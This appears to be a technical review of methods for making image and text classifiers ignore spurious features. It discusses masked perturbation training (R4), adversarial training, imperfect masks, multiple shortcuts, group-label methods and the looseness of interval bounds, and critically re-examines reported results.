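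This calculation makes unstable methods look better, because their worst group changes from run to run. If the groups on Decoy-DERM are the two labels and the variation is roughly normal, the worst group in a typical run would have an accuracy of about 74% with Cert-R4 and 66% with IBP-Ex plus the penalty. Cert-R4 is still ahead, but both figures are several points lower than reported. The effect is largest for Rand-R4 on Plant. Its average accuracy of 67.2% is barely above its reported worst-group accuracy, and the spread of 29 points suggests that many of the networks strongly favoured one label.

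On ISIC, Rand-R4 has the best worst-group and average accuracy. Adv-R4 is more than 11 points behind Rand-R4, and is also behind IBP-Ex with the penalty. This is hard to explain if R4 works by limiting the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, since a directed search should estimate that maximum better than random sampling. One reason could be that gradient search is difficult in relu networks, and another could be differences in tuning.

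Ghitu and colleagues say that R4 consistently reduces misclassifications by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. The best version of R4 for each dataset reduces worst-group error by 56% on Decoy-MNIST, 27% on Decoy-DERM, 26% on Plant and 25% on ISIC. Cert-R4 alone reduces it by only 2% on ISIC. A developer would have to choose a version without seeing the test results, so the figure for a single version is the more realistic guide.

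The comparison also leaves out PGD-Ex, with or without a gradient penalty. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, PGD-Ex with the penalty did at least as well as IBP-Ex on ISIC and Decoy-MNIST, so R4's lead over that combination might be smaller.

### Masked and relevant gradient widths

Ghitu and colleagues used the ratio of masked to relevant gradient width to test whether R4 acts specifically on the masked features. A lower ratio is better.

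| Masked width / relevant width | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.497 | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.933 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.565 | 0.992 | 0.970 | 0.835 |
| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 0.536 | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.941 |
| Rand-R4 | 0.339 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.869 |
| Adv-R4 | 0.321 | 0.985 | 0.733 | 0.889 |
| Cert-R4 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.914 | 0.842 |

Cert-R4 has by far the lowest ratios on the two datasets with planted patches. On Decoy-MNIST, this is partly because its gradient on the relevant features varies more, with a relevant width of 39.4 compared with 6.2 to 8.7 for the other treatments. Ghitu and colleagues trained Cert-R4 without weight decay on this dataset, which may explain why the network's response to the digit is less smooth.

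On Plant, the ratio for Cert-R4 is almost the same as for the untreated model, because the masked width fell from 4,011 to 89 and the relevant width fell from 4,411 to 98. Training made the network's gradient much more stable everywhere, and this measure does not show a stronger effect on the background. Cert-R4 still had the best accuracy on this dataset, so either general smoothing helps with these photographs or the width does not capture what changed.

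Ghitu and colleagues suggest that Cert-R4 gains less on Plant because the masks cover much of each image and the interval bounds are loose. They expect larger gains with smaller masks. The accuracy figures don't fit this pattern. Cert-R4's gain over IBP-Ex with the penalty is about as large on Plant as on Decoy-MNIST, where the patch is small, and its smallest gain is on ISIC, where fewer than half the images have a mask.

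The position of the irrelevant features may affect the ratio more than mask size does. In Decoy-MNIST and Decoy-DERM, the patch is always in a corner, which usually contains little of the digit or lesion, so a network can ignore the corners in every image and lose almost no useful information. In Plant and ISIC, the irrelevant regions move between images, so the network has to recognise them by their content. Planting patches of the same size at random positions throughout the image would test this explanation.

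## What does ordinary adversarial training, without a mask, do to spurious features?

Masked perturbation training changes only the features that the model should ignore. Ordinary adversarial training can change every feature within the perturbation radius, without distinguishing relevant features from irrelevant ones. The model comes to rely less on features whose connection with the label can be erased by small changes, and more on the rest. Whether this reduces reliance on irrelevant, or spurious, features therefore depends on which features are easy to alter.

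### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task in which the label y is +1 or −1. The feature x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and otherwise equals −y. Each of d other features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 4/√d = 0.04, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only about once in 30,000 examples. Ordinary training therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

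An ℓ∞ adversary of radius κ can move every weak feature by κ against the label, which moves their average by κ. It cannot change the sign of x₁ unless κ is at least 1.

| Radius κ | Accuracy of the weak features' average under attack | Accuracy of x₁ under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.08 | 0.003% | 95% |

At κ = 2η = 0.08, the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under such an attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

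They also prove that ordinary training gives a linear classifier (a support vector machine) an accuracy above 99% without an attack and below 1% with one. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, so the classifier uses only x₁ and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Their proof assumes a radius κ of at least 2η, but η is enough. Under attack, a weak feature's average contribution to the correct answer is its weight times η − κ (the paper prints 2η − κ), so the feature can only do harm once κ reaches η. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) has a matching result for finite samples. With an ℓ∞ adversary, a feature whose estimated mean is below the radius gets zero weight, while non-adversarial training keeps it.

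The adversary again acts like a lasso penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The weights on the weak features must add up to 25 to produce an average output of 1, whereas x₁ needs a weight of only 1.1.

Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.2 made the classifier ignore pixels below a certain correlation and reduced the sum of its absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7. The adversarially trained classifier's reported test accuracy is 70.05% without an attack and 74.65% with one. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an adversary that is allowed to leave the image unchanged cannot raise accuracy.

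Larger networks also lose ordinary accuracy when they drop weak features. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

### When the shortcut is hard to alter

Adversarial training removes a shortcut if x₁ is the shape of an object and the weak features are faint textures in the background. But if x₁ is a coloured patch and the weak features are subtle signs of disease, each unreliable alone, the same training makes the classifier rely on a shortcut. The paper doesn't discuss this second interpretation, but its data and proofs apply unchanged. The ordinary classifier is right at least 99% of the time whatever the value of x₁, so it would do well in a clinic where patches are unrelated to the diagnosis. The adversarially trained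 classifier uses only the patch, so its accuracy there would be 50%.

With a mask on x₁, perturbation training would have the opposite effect. The average of y·x₁ is 0.9, so perturbing that feature alone with a radius of 0.9 is enough to reduce its weight to zero in the linear classifier. The classifier can still use the signs of disease.

A shortcut can make a network harder to attack. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tinted most CIFAR-10 images from five classes red and most from the other five green, and gave the remaining images the opposite tint. They trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same link between tint and class. As the link got stronger, accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy without an attack. The tint added 0.25 to one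 colour channel of every pixel, which is about eight times 8/255, so a perturbation of radius 8/255 cannot undo it.

### The norm and the scale of the features

Moayeri and colleagues also analyse a linear model in which the label is a weighted sum of relevant features plus noise. The irrelevant features correlate with the relevant ones but add no information about the label once those are known. With unlimited data, training without adversarial perturbations gives the irrelevant features zero weight, so any reliance on them must come from the perturbations.

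If σ is the model's root mean square error without an attack, the expected worst-case loss is

σ² + 2√(2/π) · κσ‖w‖_* + κ²‖w‖_*²

As in the adversarial regression described earlier, ‖w‖_* is the sum of the absolute weights under the ℓ∞ rule and the Euclidean length of w under the ℓ₂ rule. Under the ℓ₁ rule, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input, it is the largest absolute weight.

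An example, not from the paper, shows why this matters. Suppose an irrelevant feature is almost a copy of the only relevant one, so a model can replace one with the other with little loss of accuracy. The table gives ‖w‖_* for three models with the same output.

| Rule | Relevant feature only, weight 1 | Even split, weights ½ and ½ | Irrelevant feature only, at three times the scale, weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
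| ℓ₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| ℓ₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Splitting the weight between the two features makes the model harder to attack under the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ rules, but not under the ℓ∞ rule, where the adversary can move both features by the full radius. Under all three rules, adversarial training favors an irrelevant feature on a larger scale, because the model can use it with less weight.

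Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a model with two relevant and three irrelevant features, and measured reliance as the share of total squared weight on the irrelevant ones. This share rose with the perturbation radius for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ perturbations. For ℓ₁, it levelled off at three fifths, the proportion of irrelevant features, because the best weights are all equal at a large radius. For ℓ∞, the model ignored the irrelevant features until the researchers scaled them up.

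They conclude that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on irrelevant features only when those features have a larger scale than the relevant ones, which is too strong as a general rule. An irrelevant feature that summarises several relevant ones can attract weight without having a larger scale. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, where both features are relevant, independent and of variance 1, and an irrelevant feature almost equals (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which also has variance 1. A model can put a single weight of 1.41 on the irrelevant feature instead of weights of 1 on both x₁ and x₂, which lowers the ℓ∞ penalty from 2 to 1.41.

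### Tests on image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way, using 20 adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models, both standard image networks. Training used ℓ₂ perturbations for half of the models and ℓ∞ perturbations for the other half, with five radii for each norm.

Two of the tests put objects on new backgrounds. *ImageNet-9* sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. One version takes the new background from another image of the same class, and another takes it from a random image. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between these two versions. *Waterbirds* combines pictures of land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land or water, which match the bird in 95% of the training images. Its gap is the difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds.

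| Adversarially trained models with a larger gap than the ordinary model | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence is fairly consistent for ℓ₂ training, but the counts for ℓ∞ training are about what we would expect if it had no general effect. On a wider network, some ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps than the ordinary model, and the researchers say their theory does not explain this.

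Training with the largest radii also makes networks worse at recognising objects, which may by itself make them rely more on backgrounds. Adversarial training with an ℓ₂ radius of 5 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 75.8% to 56.1%. Random backgrounds reduced this network's ImageNet-9 accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

The Waterbirds result is less direct, because the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer, without an adversary. It shows that backgrounds are more useful to a classifier built on robust features, but it does not show how much the original classifier used them.

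Moayeri and colleagues also compared accuracy on two other datasets. *ImageNet-C* adds noise, blur and similar damage to whole images, while *ObjectNet* shows household objects in unusual positions and places. In the adversarially trained models, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in line with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell further. They attribute the extra loss to reliance on backgrounds. However, ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint of the objects, and a network could fail on an upside-down chair without relying on the background.

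Relative core sensitivity (RCS), which compares the damage from noise on relevant and irrelevant regions, fell as the ℓ₂ radius grew but did not fall consistently with ℓ∞ training. On RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, a closely related score fell with both. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to alter in a thousand-class task than in a ten-class one, because a small change is enough to make a background fit some other class. They did not test this explanation separately.

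Singla and colleagues had earlier found an average RCS of 44 for ordinary ResNets and 38 for adversarially trained ones. The type of network made a bigger difference in their comparison, where convolutional networks averaged 41 and transformers 23. Training data may matter even more. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites ImageNet research that found reliance on spurious cues depends more on a model's training data than on its training method.

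Training with masks has the opposite effect. When Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with noise and a gradient penalty on the irrelevant regions, RCS rose from 62.4 to 75.9, averaged over four runs. Accuracy with noise on the irrelevant regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. These networks were trained on different data from the pretrained ResNets, so only the changes in these scores are comparable, not the scores themselves.

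### When adversarial training reduces the reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which unmasked adversarial training helps. Their data has one relevant and one irrelevant feature, both normally distributed around a positive or negative mean. The relevant feature's mean always has the sign of the label, and the irrelevant feature's mean has that sign in a fraction ζ of the training examples. The further apart a feature's two means are, relative to its spread, the easier it is to classify examples by that feature.

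To keep the mathematics tractable, they fit a linear classifier to the original data, perturb every example once against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compare the two on test data in which the irrelevant feature is no longer linked to the label. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier was more accurate over a wide range of conditions when that link was moderate in the training data. When the link was strong, the second classifier was more accurate only if the relevant feature was easier to classify by than the irrelevant one. The ℓ₂ perturbations showed no reliable benefit.

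A rough calculation, not from the paper, would explain the ℓ∞ pattern. Suppose the means are ±1 for the relevant feature and ±1.5 for the irrelevant one. The average of the label times the relevant feature is 1. For the irrelevant feature, it is (2ζ − 1) × 1.5, which is 0.6 for ζ = 0.7 and 1.35 for ζ = 0.95. The adversary subtracts κ from both averages, so the smaller one shrinks proportionally more. The smaller average belongs to the irrelevant feature when the link is moderate (ζ = 0.7) and to the relevant feature when the link is strong (ζ = 0.95).

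Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, including some with standard adversarial training, where the perturbations change at every step. All their experiments use linear classifiers on artificial data. The theoretical maps use a radius of 0.01, with means between 0.5 and 3, so the gains there are probably small.

Networks also tend to learn simple features first, a concern related to ease of classification. Moayeri and colleagues cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) for this tendency. There is no direct reason to expect adversarial training to correct it, because a simple feature can be easy or hard to alter.

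A made-up example shows both cases. A simple feature is +a for one class and −a for the other. A more complex feature is 0 for one class and either −2 or 2 for the other, so a classifier needs two thresholds, at −1 and 1. Suppose ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the simple feature. If a is 0.1, an ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.5 can flip the simple feature's sign but cannot push the complex feature across a threshold, so adversarial training favours the complex feature. If a is 5 and the radius is 2, the adversary can push the complex feature across a threshold but cannot flip the simple feature's sign, so adversarial training reinforces the reliance on the simple feature. A bright patch beside a lesion is closer to the second case.

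### Clearer gradients and stable explanations

Some evidence suggests that adversarially trained models use more sensible features. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible structures for adversarially trained ones. The researchers also let an adversary change images much more than in training. Images changed to fool an adversarially trained network often looked like members of another class, while those changed to fool an ordinary network often looked like noisy versions of the original.

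These observations fit the theory, since a robust network has to give up patterns that tiny changes can erase, many of which people do not see. But backgrounds are visible, and a robust network can still use them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) uses an adversarially trained network to discover spurious features because its gradients are easier to interpret. The units behind Salient ImageNet also came from such a network, and some of them responded to irrelevant features.

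Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that methods for keeping a model's explanations stable under attack could leave it highlighting the same background region before and after every perturbation. They do not test this, but the linear model 5x₂ from the previous section shows that it is possible. They also credit Tsipras and colleagues with showing that adversarial training directs models towards shape. Those 2018 experiments do not compare shape with texture, so they support only the weaker claim about visible structures.

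As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose adding several terms to adversarial training. One keeps the explanation stable under attack, and another pulls it towards a reference map of important regions. The explanation is a Grad-CAM map, which shows where a late layer of the network contributes to the class score. The reference map is a greyscale copy of the image, used to avoid drawing masks. But brightness does not separate an object from its background, so a bright patch beside a lesion would count as important.

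Their method was far more accurate under attack than the six alternatives and the untreated network in their main comparison. On LabelMe, a set of photographs, it reached 55.7%, and the next best method reached 7.3%. None of the alternatives was standard adversarial training with PGD, so the gain could come from the adversarial examples alone. They also measured how much the predicted probability falls when the highlighted region is removed. This tests whether the model uses the region, but a network that highlights and uses the background would score well too.

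Chen and colleagues also claim that their models are provably less affected by a change of background than models given ordinary adversarial training. Their bound depends on the gradient with respect to the background, and they assume that their training makes this gradient smaller. The training has no information about which pixels belong to the background when it uses a greyscale image instead of a mask.

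## What if the masks are few, wrong or incomplete?

Missing masks seem to do little harm if they are missing at random, at least on simple images. Masks that spill over onto relevant features are a bigger problem. Masks that cover only one of several shortcuts are too, because training with them can make the model worse on some images than it was before.

### Where masks come from

In Decoy-MNIST and Decoy-DERM, the masks are exact because the researchers planted the shortcut. For real data, people can outline irrelevant regions by hand, or a program can find them if they look similar in every image, as Rieger and colleagues' program did with the coloured patches. In Plant, an automatic procedure separated the leaves from the background. For Decoy-IMDB, Ghitu and colleagues used an existing method that picks out suspicious words.

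Salient ImageNet needed little human effort per mask, because its workers judged units of a network instead of single images. About 25,000 judgements produced masks for more than a million images. But if the workers misjudge a unit, every mask made from that unit is wrong.

Researchers often call masks costly, especially where only experts can draw them, but the papers discussed here give no prices.

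### Training with fewer masks

A network does not receive the mask as an input, so it can't ignore a patch only in the images that have masks, unless it memorises those images. If only a random share q of the examples have masks, the gradient penalty averaged over the training set is about q times what it would be if every example had one. A developer can correct for this by dividing the penalty strength λ by q, though this makes the penalty noisier.

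This reasoning fails if the gaps are systematic. If a program always misses dark patches, the network can still use them, however many pale patches the program finds.

On Decoy-MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues removed a growing share of the masks but kept all the training images and the strength of each penalty the same. Worst-group accuracy fell quickly with the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex, but Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 did much better. Cert-R4 kept its accuracy until there were no masks left. In their introduction, they claim that R4 works with masks on just 20% of the training examples.

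The comparison between methods is misleading because the researchers also reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. When they held weight decay fixed, the share of masks hardly mattered for the methods that used it, so the weaker weight decay probably caused the rapid fall. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, so the reduction did not affect it.

The 20% claim holds for Cert-R4 on Decoy-MNIST, but this is an easy test. Masks for 20% of the standard 60,000 training images still amount to 12,000, or about 300 for each of the 40 combinations of digit and corner.

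Ghitu and colleagues also cite ISIC, where Cert-R4 did well although fewer than half the images have masks. The images without masks have no patch, so this result doesn't show how well Cert-R4 works when some patches lack masks.

Another experiment removed images and masks together, so the share of images with masks stayed the same. Cert-R4 lost less than 10% accuracy on both Decoy-MNIST and Decoy-DERM, while the gradient penalty performed poorly. This result is useful to a developer with a small dataset, but the experiment doesn't test whether most of the masks in a large dataset are unnecessary.

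### Masks in the wrong place

Ghitu and colleagues then corrupted the masks in four ways and trained R4 on them. They moved the masks far from the patch, shifted them slightly so that they still overlapped it, shrank them, or enlarged them. Enlarging the masks reduced accuracy the most, and shrinking them had very little effect. Shifted and misplaced masks also lowered accuracy, particularly on Decoy-DERM, where the patches are larger. Ghitu and colleagues describe these results as trends, without giving figures.

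They attribute the damage from dilated and shifted masks both to suppressing relevant features and to leaving part of the patch unmasked. But a dilated mask still covers the whole patch, so its damage must come from the relevant features it also covers.

The result for shrinking is more surprising, because a mask that covers only the centre of a uniform patch leaves a rim that still reveals the label. In the linear model of Proposition 1, where every irrelevant feature is a copy of the label, all the weight could move to the unmasked copies. Decoy-DERM uses a convolutional network, in which the weights that respond to the rim also respond to the centre, so a penalty on one affects the other. The network for Decoy-MNIST is fully connected, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, but a thin rim may be slower to learn than the digit. A developer should not assume that masks which miss part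 of an artefact are harmless.

Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize the quality of masks over their number. That seems sensible, although the evidence comes from two datasets with planted patches.

### Several shortcuts at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a developer treats one shortcut and misses another. Its *UrbanCars* dataset contains composite pictures in which a model must classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and an object beside the car (a fire hydrant or a cow, for example) each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of these images, or 20 of the 8,000 reported in the paper's supplement.

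They tested methods that use labels for the shortcut instead of masks, including group DRO and *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). DFR trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on data with balanced groups. The table shows accuracies calculated from the accuracy gaps they reported.

| UrbanCars accuracy | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
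| Untreated | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DFR, background labels | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR, object labels | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR, both labels | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

With background labels alone, group DRO gained about 10 points where the background was mismatched but lost about 17 where the object was mismatched. Using only object labels had the reverse effect. DFR showed the same pattern more weakly.

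Li and colleagues found similar trade-offs on ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to test images lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training that varied the texture of images increased the effect of the watermark on the carton class from 30 points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three images and is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

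None of these experiments used masks, but a theoretical analysis in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) suggests that masks would have the same problem. The analysis is of a linear model in which the relevant feature and each shortcut are independent clues to the label, and the model combines them by multiplying their odds.

Suppose the relevant feature matches the label 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), the background 80% (4 to 1) and the object 95% (19 to 1). If only the object is mismatched, the odds in favour of the correct label are 9 × 4 / 19, or about 1.9, so the model is right. After training to ignore the background, the odds fall to 9/19, or about 0.47, and the model is wrong. The model gives the object the same weight as before, but the background no longer helps the relevant feature outweigh it.

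A wider accuracy gap therefore does not prove that the model relies more on the untreated shortcut, although Li and colleagues assume it does. When both clues are mismatched, the odds rise from 0.12 to 0.47. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can cause errors in other groups that were previously classified correctly. The UrbanCars figures fit this, because accuracy with both clues mismatched rose in every treated row.

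Alavi also trained networks on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Alavi treated a shortcut by editing the training images so that it no longer matched the label, which is close to what masked perturbation training does with a large radius. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark didn't match the label fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%.

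Wrong masks do more damage when some shortcuts have no mask at all. If a mask covers the bird by mistake, a large perturbation can change the bird while the label stays the same. Alavi analyses edits with this fault. In the linear model, let p be the probability that the relevant feature matches the label. If one shortcut with matching probability ρ remains untreated, every group is classified correctly only if the share of faulty training examples is below

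(p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

For p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90, the limit is 5.6%. If no shortcut remains, 0.5 replaces ρ and the limit is 50%. With the bird photographs, making 5% of the edits faulty cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when training treated only the background. Errors in real masks are probably less harmful than these figures suggest, because a misplaced mask usually distorts the relevant feature rather than changing it to the other class's feature.

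### Is the fault in the masks or in the training?

Ghitu and colleagues accept the problem of several shortcuts as a limitation, but argue that it arises mainly when developers identify irrelevant features and obtain masks. They believe R4 would work if the masks were accurate and complete.

They are right that complete information largely solves the problem. Group DRO did far better with both sets of labels, and so did Alavi's networks after training on both kinds of edit. But masks do not have to be complete. In the numerical example, ignoring the object alone is enough, because the relevant feature's odds of 9 outweigh the background's odds of 4. Developers should therefore mask the strongest shortcuts first.

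Nobody can tell from the training data whether the masks cover enough. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that standard tests check whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it uses relevant features. Heo and colleagues suspected that ISIC contains misleading patterns besides the patches, and no masks exist for those.

Some shortcuts also cannot be masked, because a mask marks places in an image and cannot separate an object's shape from its texture or from a watermark printed across it. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on transformers with several shortcuts, describes a similar problem, which is that a single word or pixel may carry information from more than one shortcut. It also says that how shortcuts interact is still not understood.

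A developer could mask everything except the object instead of listing the shortcuts. This would cover unknown shortcuts outside the object, but it would also make any error in the object's outline more serious. An outline that is too tight has the same effect as a dilated mask.

### Methods that need fewer hand-drawn masks

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, mark the relevant region and leave everything else unmarked. They argue that it is easier to point out the right reason than to list every possible wrong one. They also avoid adding a penalty to the usual loss, because the two terms can pull the parameters in opposite directions. Instead, training alternates between two stages:

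1. The whole network learns from the labels as usual.
2. The network processes each marked image twice, once in full and once with everything outside the marked region blacked out. An extra layer, placed after the convolutional layers, learns to make the features of the full image resemble those of the blacked-out one. All other parameters stay fixed.

Tao and Shokri trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. They then tested whether the networks had learned the intended rule by showing them plain triangles and circles. In one experiment, 90% of the training images belonged to one class, and only images from the smaller class had marks. With 50 training images, five had marks.

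| Accuracy on triangles and circles | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 56.1% | 57.3% | 73.1% | 83.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 54.9% | 57.4% | 70.7% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, a tenth of images marked | 58.0% | 64.2% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| Two stages, all images marked | 61.8% | 65.7% | 81.1% | 82.5% |

Marking a tenth of the images gave most of the benefit of marking them all with 100 or 500 images, and there was no benefit with 1,000. In a similar test with triangles and pentagons, it gave a smaller share of the benefit. With 50 training images, marking a tenth raised accuracy from 57.3% to 61.8%, while marking every image raised it to 79.9%. These tests on drawings show that a few marks can help when data is scarce, but not whether the method removes a strong shortcut like the skin patch.

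Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalise the activations inside a convolutional network instead of its input gradient. Convolutional layers preserve the layout of an image, so the method can shrink the mask to each layer's size and still cover the matching area. The penalty is the sum of the activations in that area, averaged over several layers.

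This avoids the second round of differentiation that makes the gradient penalty slow. On a ResNet-18, training ran at 36.7 steps per second, compared with 12.5 for the gradient penalty and 38.5 for ordinary training.

An activation penalty can also detect a shortcut that the gradient penalty misses. In the earlier clip model, the output is flat at x = 1, but the hidden unit relu(10x + 1) has an activation of 11 there, so the activation penalty is large. However, if the network's activations are zero wherever there is a patch, the zeros may reveal the patch. This does not matter if every image has a patch, but it could in ISIC, where only images of harmless lesions have them.

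Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 5,232 chest X-rays of children, to which they added the letters "ABC" for healthy lungs and "XYZ" for pneumonia. Swapping the letters at test time hardly affected networks trained with the activation penalty, and they did almost as well as networks trained without any letters. This held for three types of network, whereas the gradient penalty failed on one type and the influence-function penalty on another. Like Heo and colleagues in their Decoy-MNIST experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength using validation images with altered shortcuts, which a developer may not have.

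They then replaced the exact masks with automatic ones. They trained a *teacher* network on a small set of X-rays without letters, equal in size to 10% or 1% of the training data. The mask for each remaining image covered the areas where the teacher's input gradient was close to zero, assuming that a teacher trained without the letters would not respond to them.

These masks were inaccurate but worked well for pneumonia, even with the 1% teacher. They worked poorly on knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, where only one of the three types of network still performed well, and it remained somewhat sensitive to the letters. Enlarging the masks to cover more of the letters did not help, and it made two types of network more sensitive to them. Ghitu and colleagues also found that enlarging masks did harm.

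### Group labels instead of masks

A group label records only which shortcut values an image contains, such as "patch" or "no patch". It takes less work than an outline and can describe properties that can't be outlined. Group DRO needs a label for every training image, but DFR needs labels only for the data used to retrain the last layer, so a small balanced set may be enough. The clean X-rays used to train the teacher could perhaps have been used to retrain the last layer instead.

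Group labels are of little use when a group is empty, as with cancers beside a patch in ISIC. As the number of shortcuts grows, the rarest groups quickly become empty. Alavi added four shortcuts to each of 8,000 images of cats and dogs. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, so the expected number of images with all four mismatched was 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with group DRO and 43.6% with DFR, compared with 70.9% after training on images with all four shortcuts randomised. Masks on the right images can help here because they let training change a feature even if the data contains no example of that change.

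Few studies directly compare group-label methods with mask-based ones. In the experiments by Heo and colleagues described earlier, group DRO had a lower worst-group accuracy than the gradient penalty on all three datasets, though the group DRO result on Decoy-MNIST is doubtful. Ghitu and colleagues did not test any group-label method.

Alavi's more recent comparison uses edited images, which are a reasonable stand-in for masks. Exact edits replace only the shortcut, as perturbations with perfect masks would. Generated edits, made by an automatic image editor, often fail to change the shortcut. The datasets are UrbanCars, Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of portraits in which gender predicts blond hair.

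| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available |
| Generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits beat both group-label methods, but generated edits did worse than either. If masks behave similarly, they are worth the extra work only when they are accurate. On CelebA, the generated edits did not help, and a person's gender would also be hard to mark with a mask. Group labels are the better choice for a shortcut like gender, if every group has enough examples.

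The ranking of the group-label methods is less certain. On UrbanCars, DFR reached 86.9% in Alavi's experiments, but only 44.5% in Li and colleagues' experiments when both the background and the object were mismatched. The two teams may have retrained the last layer on different data. The UrbanCars validation images are balanced, so they include far more of the rare combinations than the training set, which has only 20 images with both clues mismatched.

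## Do these methods work on large models and on text?

Interval bounds become much looser as a network gets deeper or wider, and the two teams that combined them with masks report interval-bound results only for small networks trained from scratch. Adversarial search and random sampling have worked on the image network ResNet-18 and on BERT, an early language model. For the far larger models behind chatbots, researchers use pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue, without masks or bounds.

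### Why the bounds loosen

Interval bound propagation (IBP) adds up the absolute effects of every path from an input to an output, so it doesn't account for cancellation between them. Suppose a change in one pixel reaches the output through 500 hidden units, each contributing +1 or −1 at random. The contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 22 in size (the square root of 500), but the IBP bound is 500.

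Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define *tightness* as the width of the smallest correct interval divided by the width that IBP calculates, so 1 means exact. They calculated it for linear networks with random initial weights. With one hidden layer of 500 units, the tightness is 0.056, so the calculated interval is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls with the square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. For six layers with at least 500 units in each hidden layer, their formula implies an interval more than 5,000 times too wide. In ReLU networks with one wide hidden layer, tightness is only about 1.4 times higher than in linear ones.

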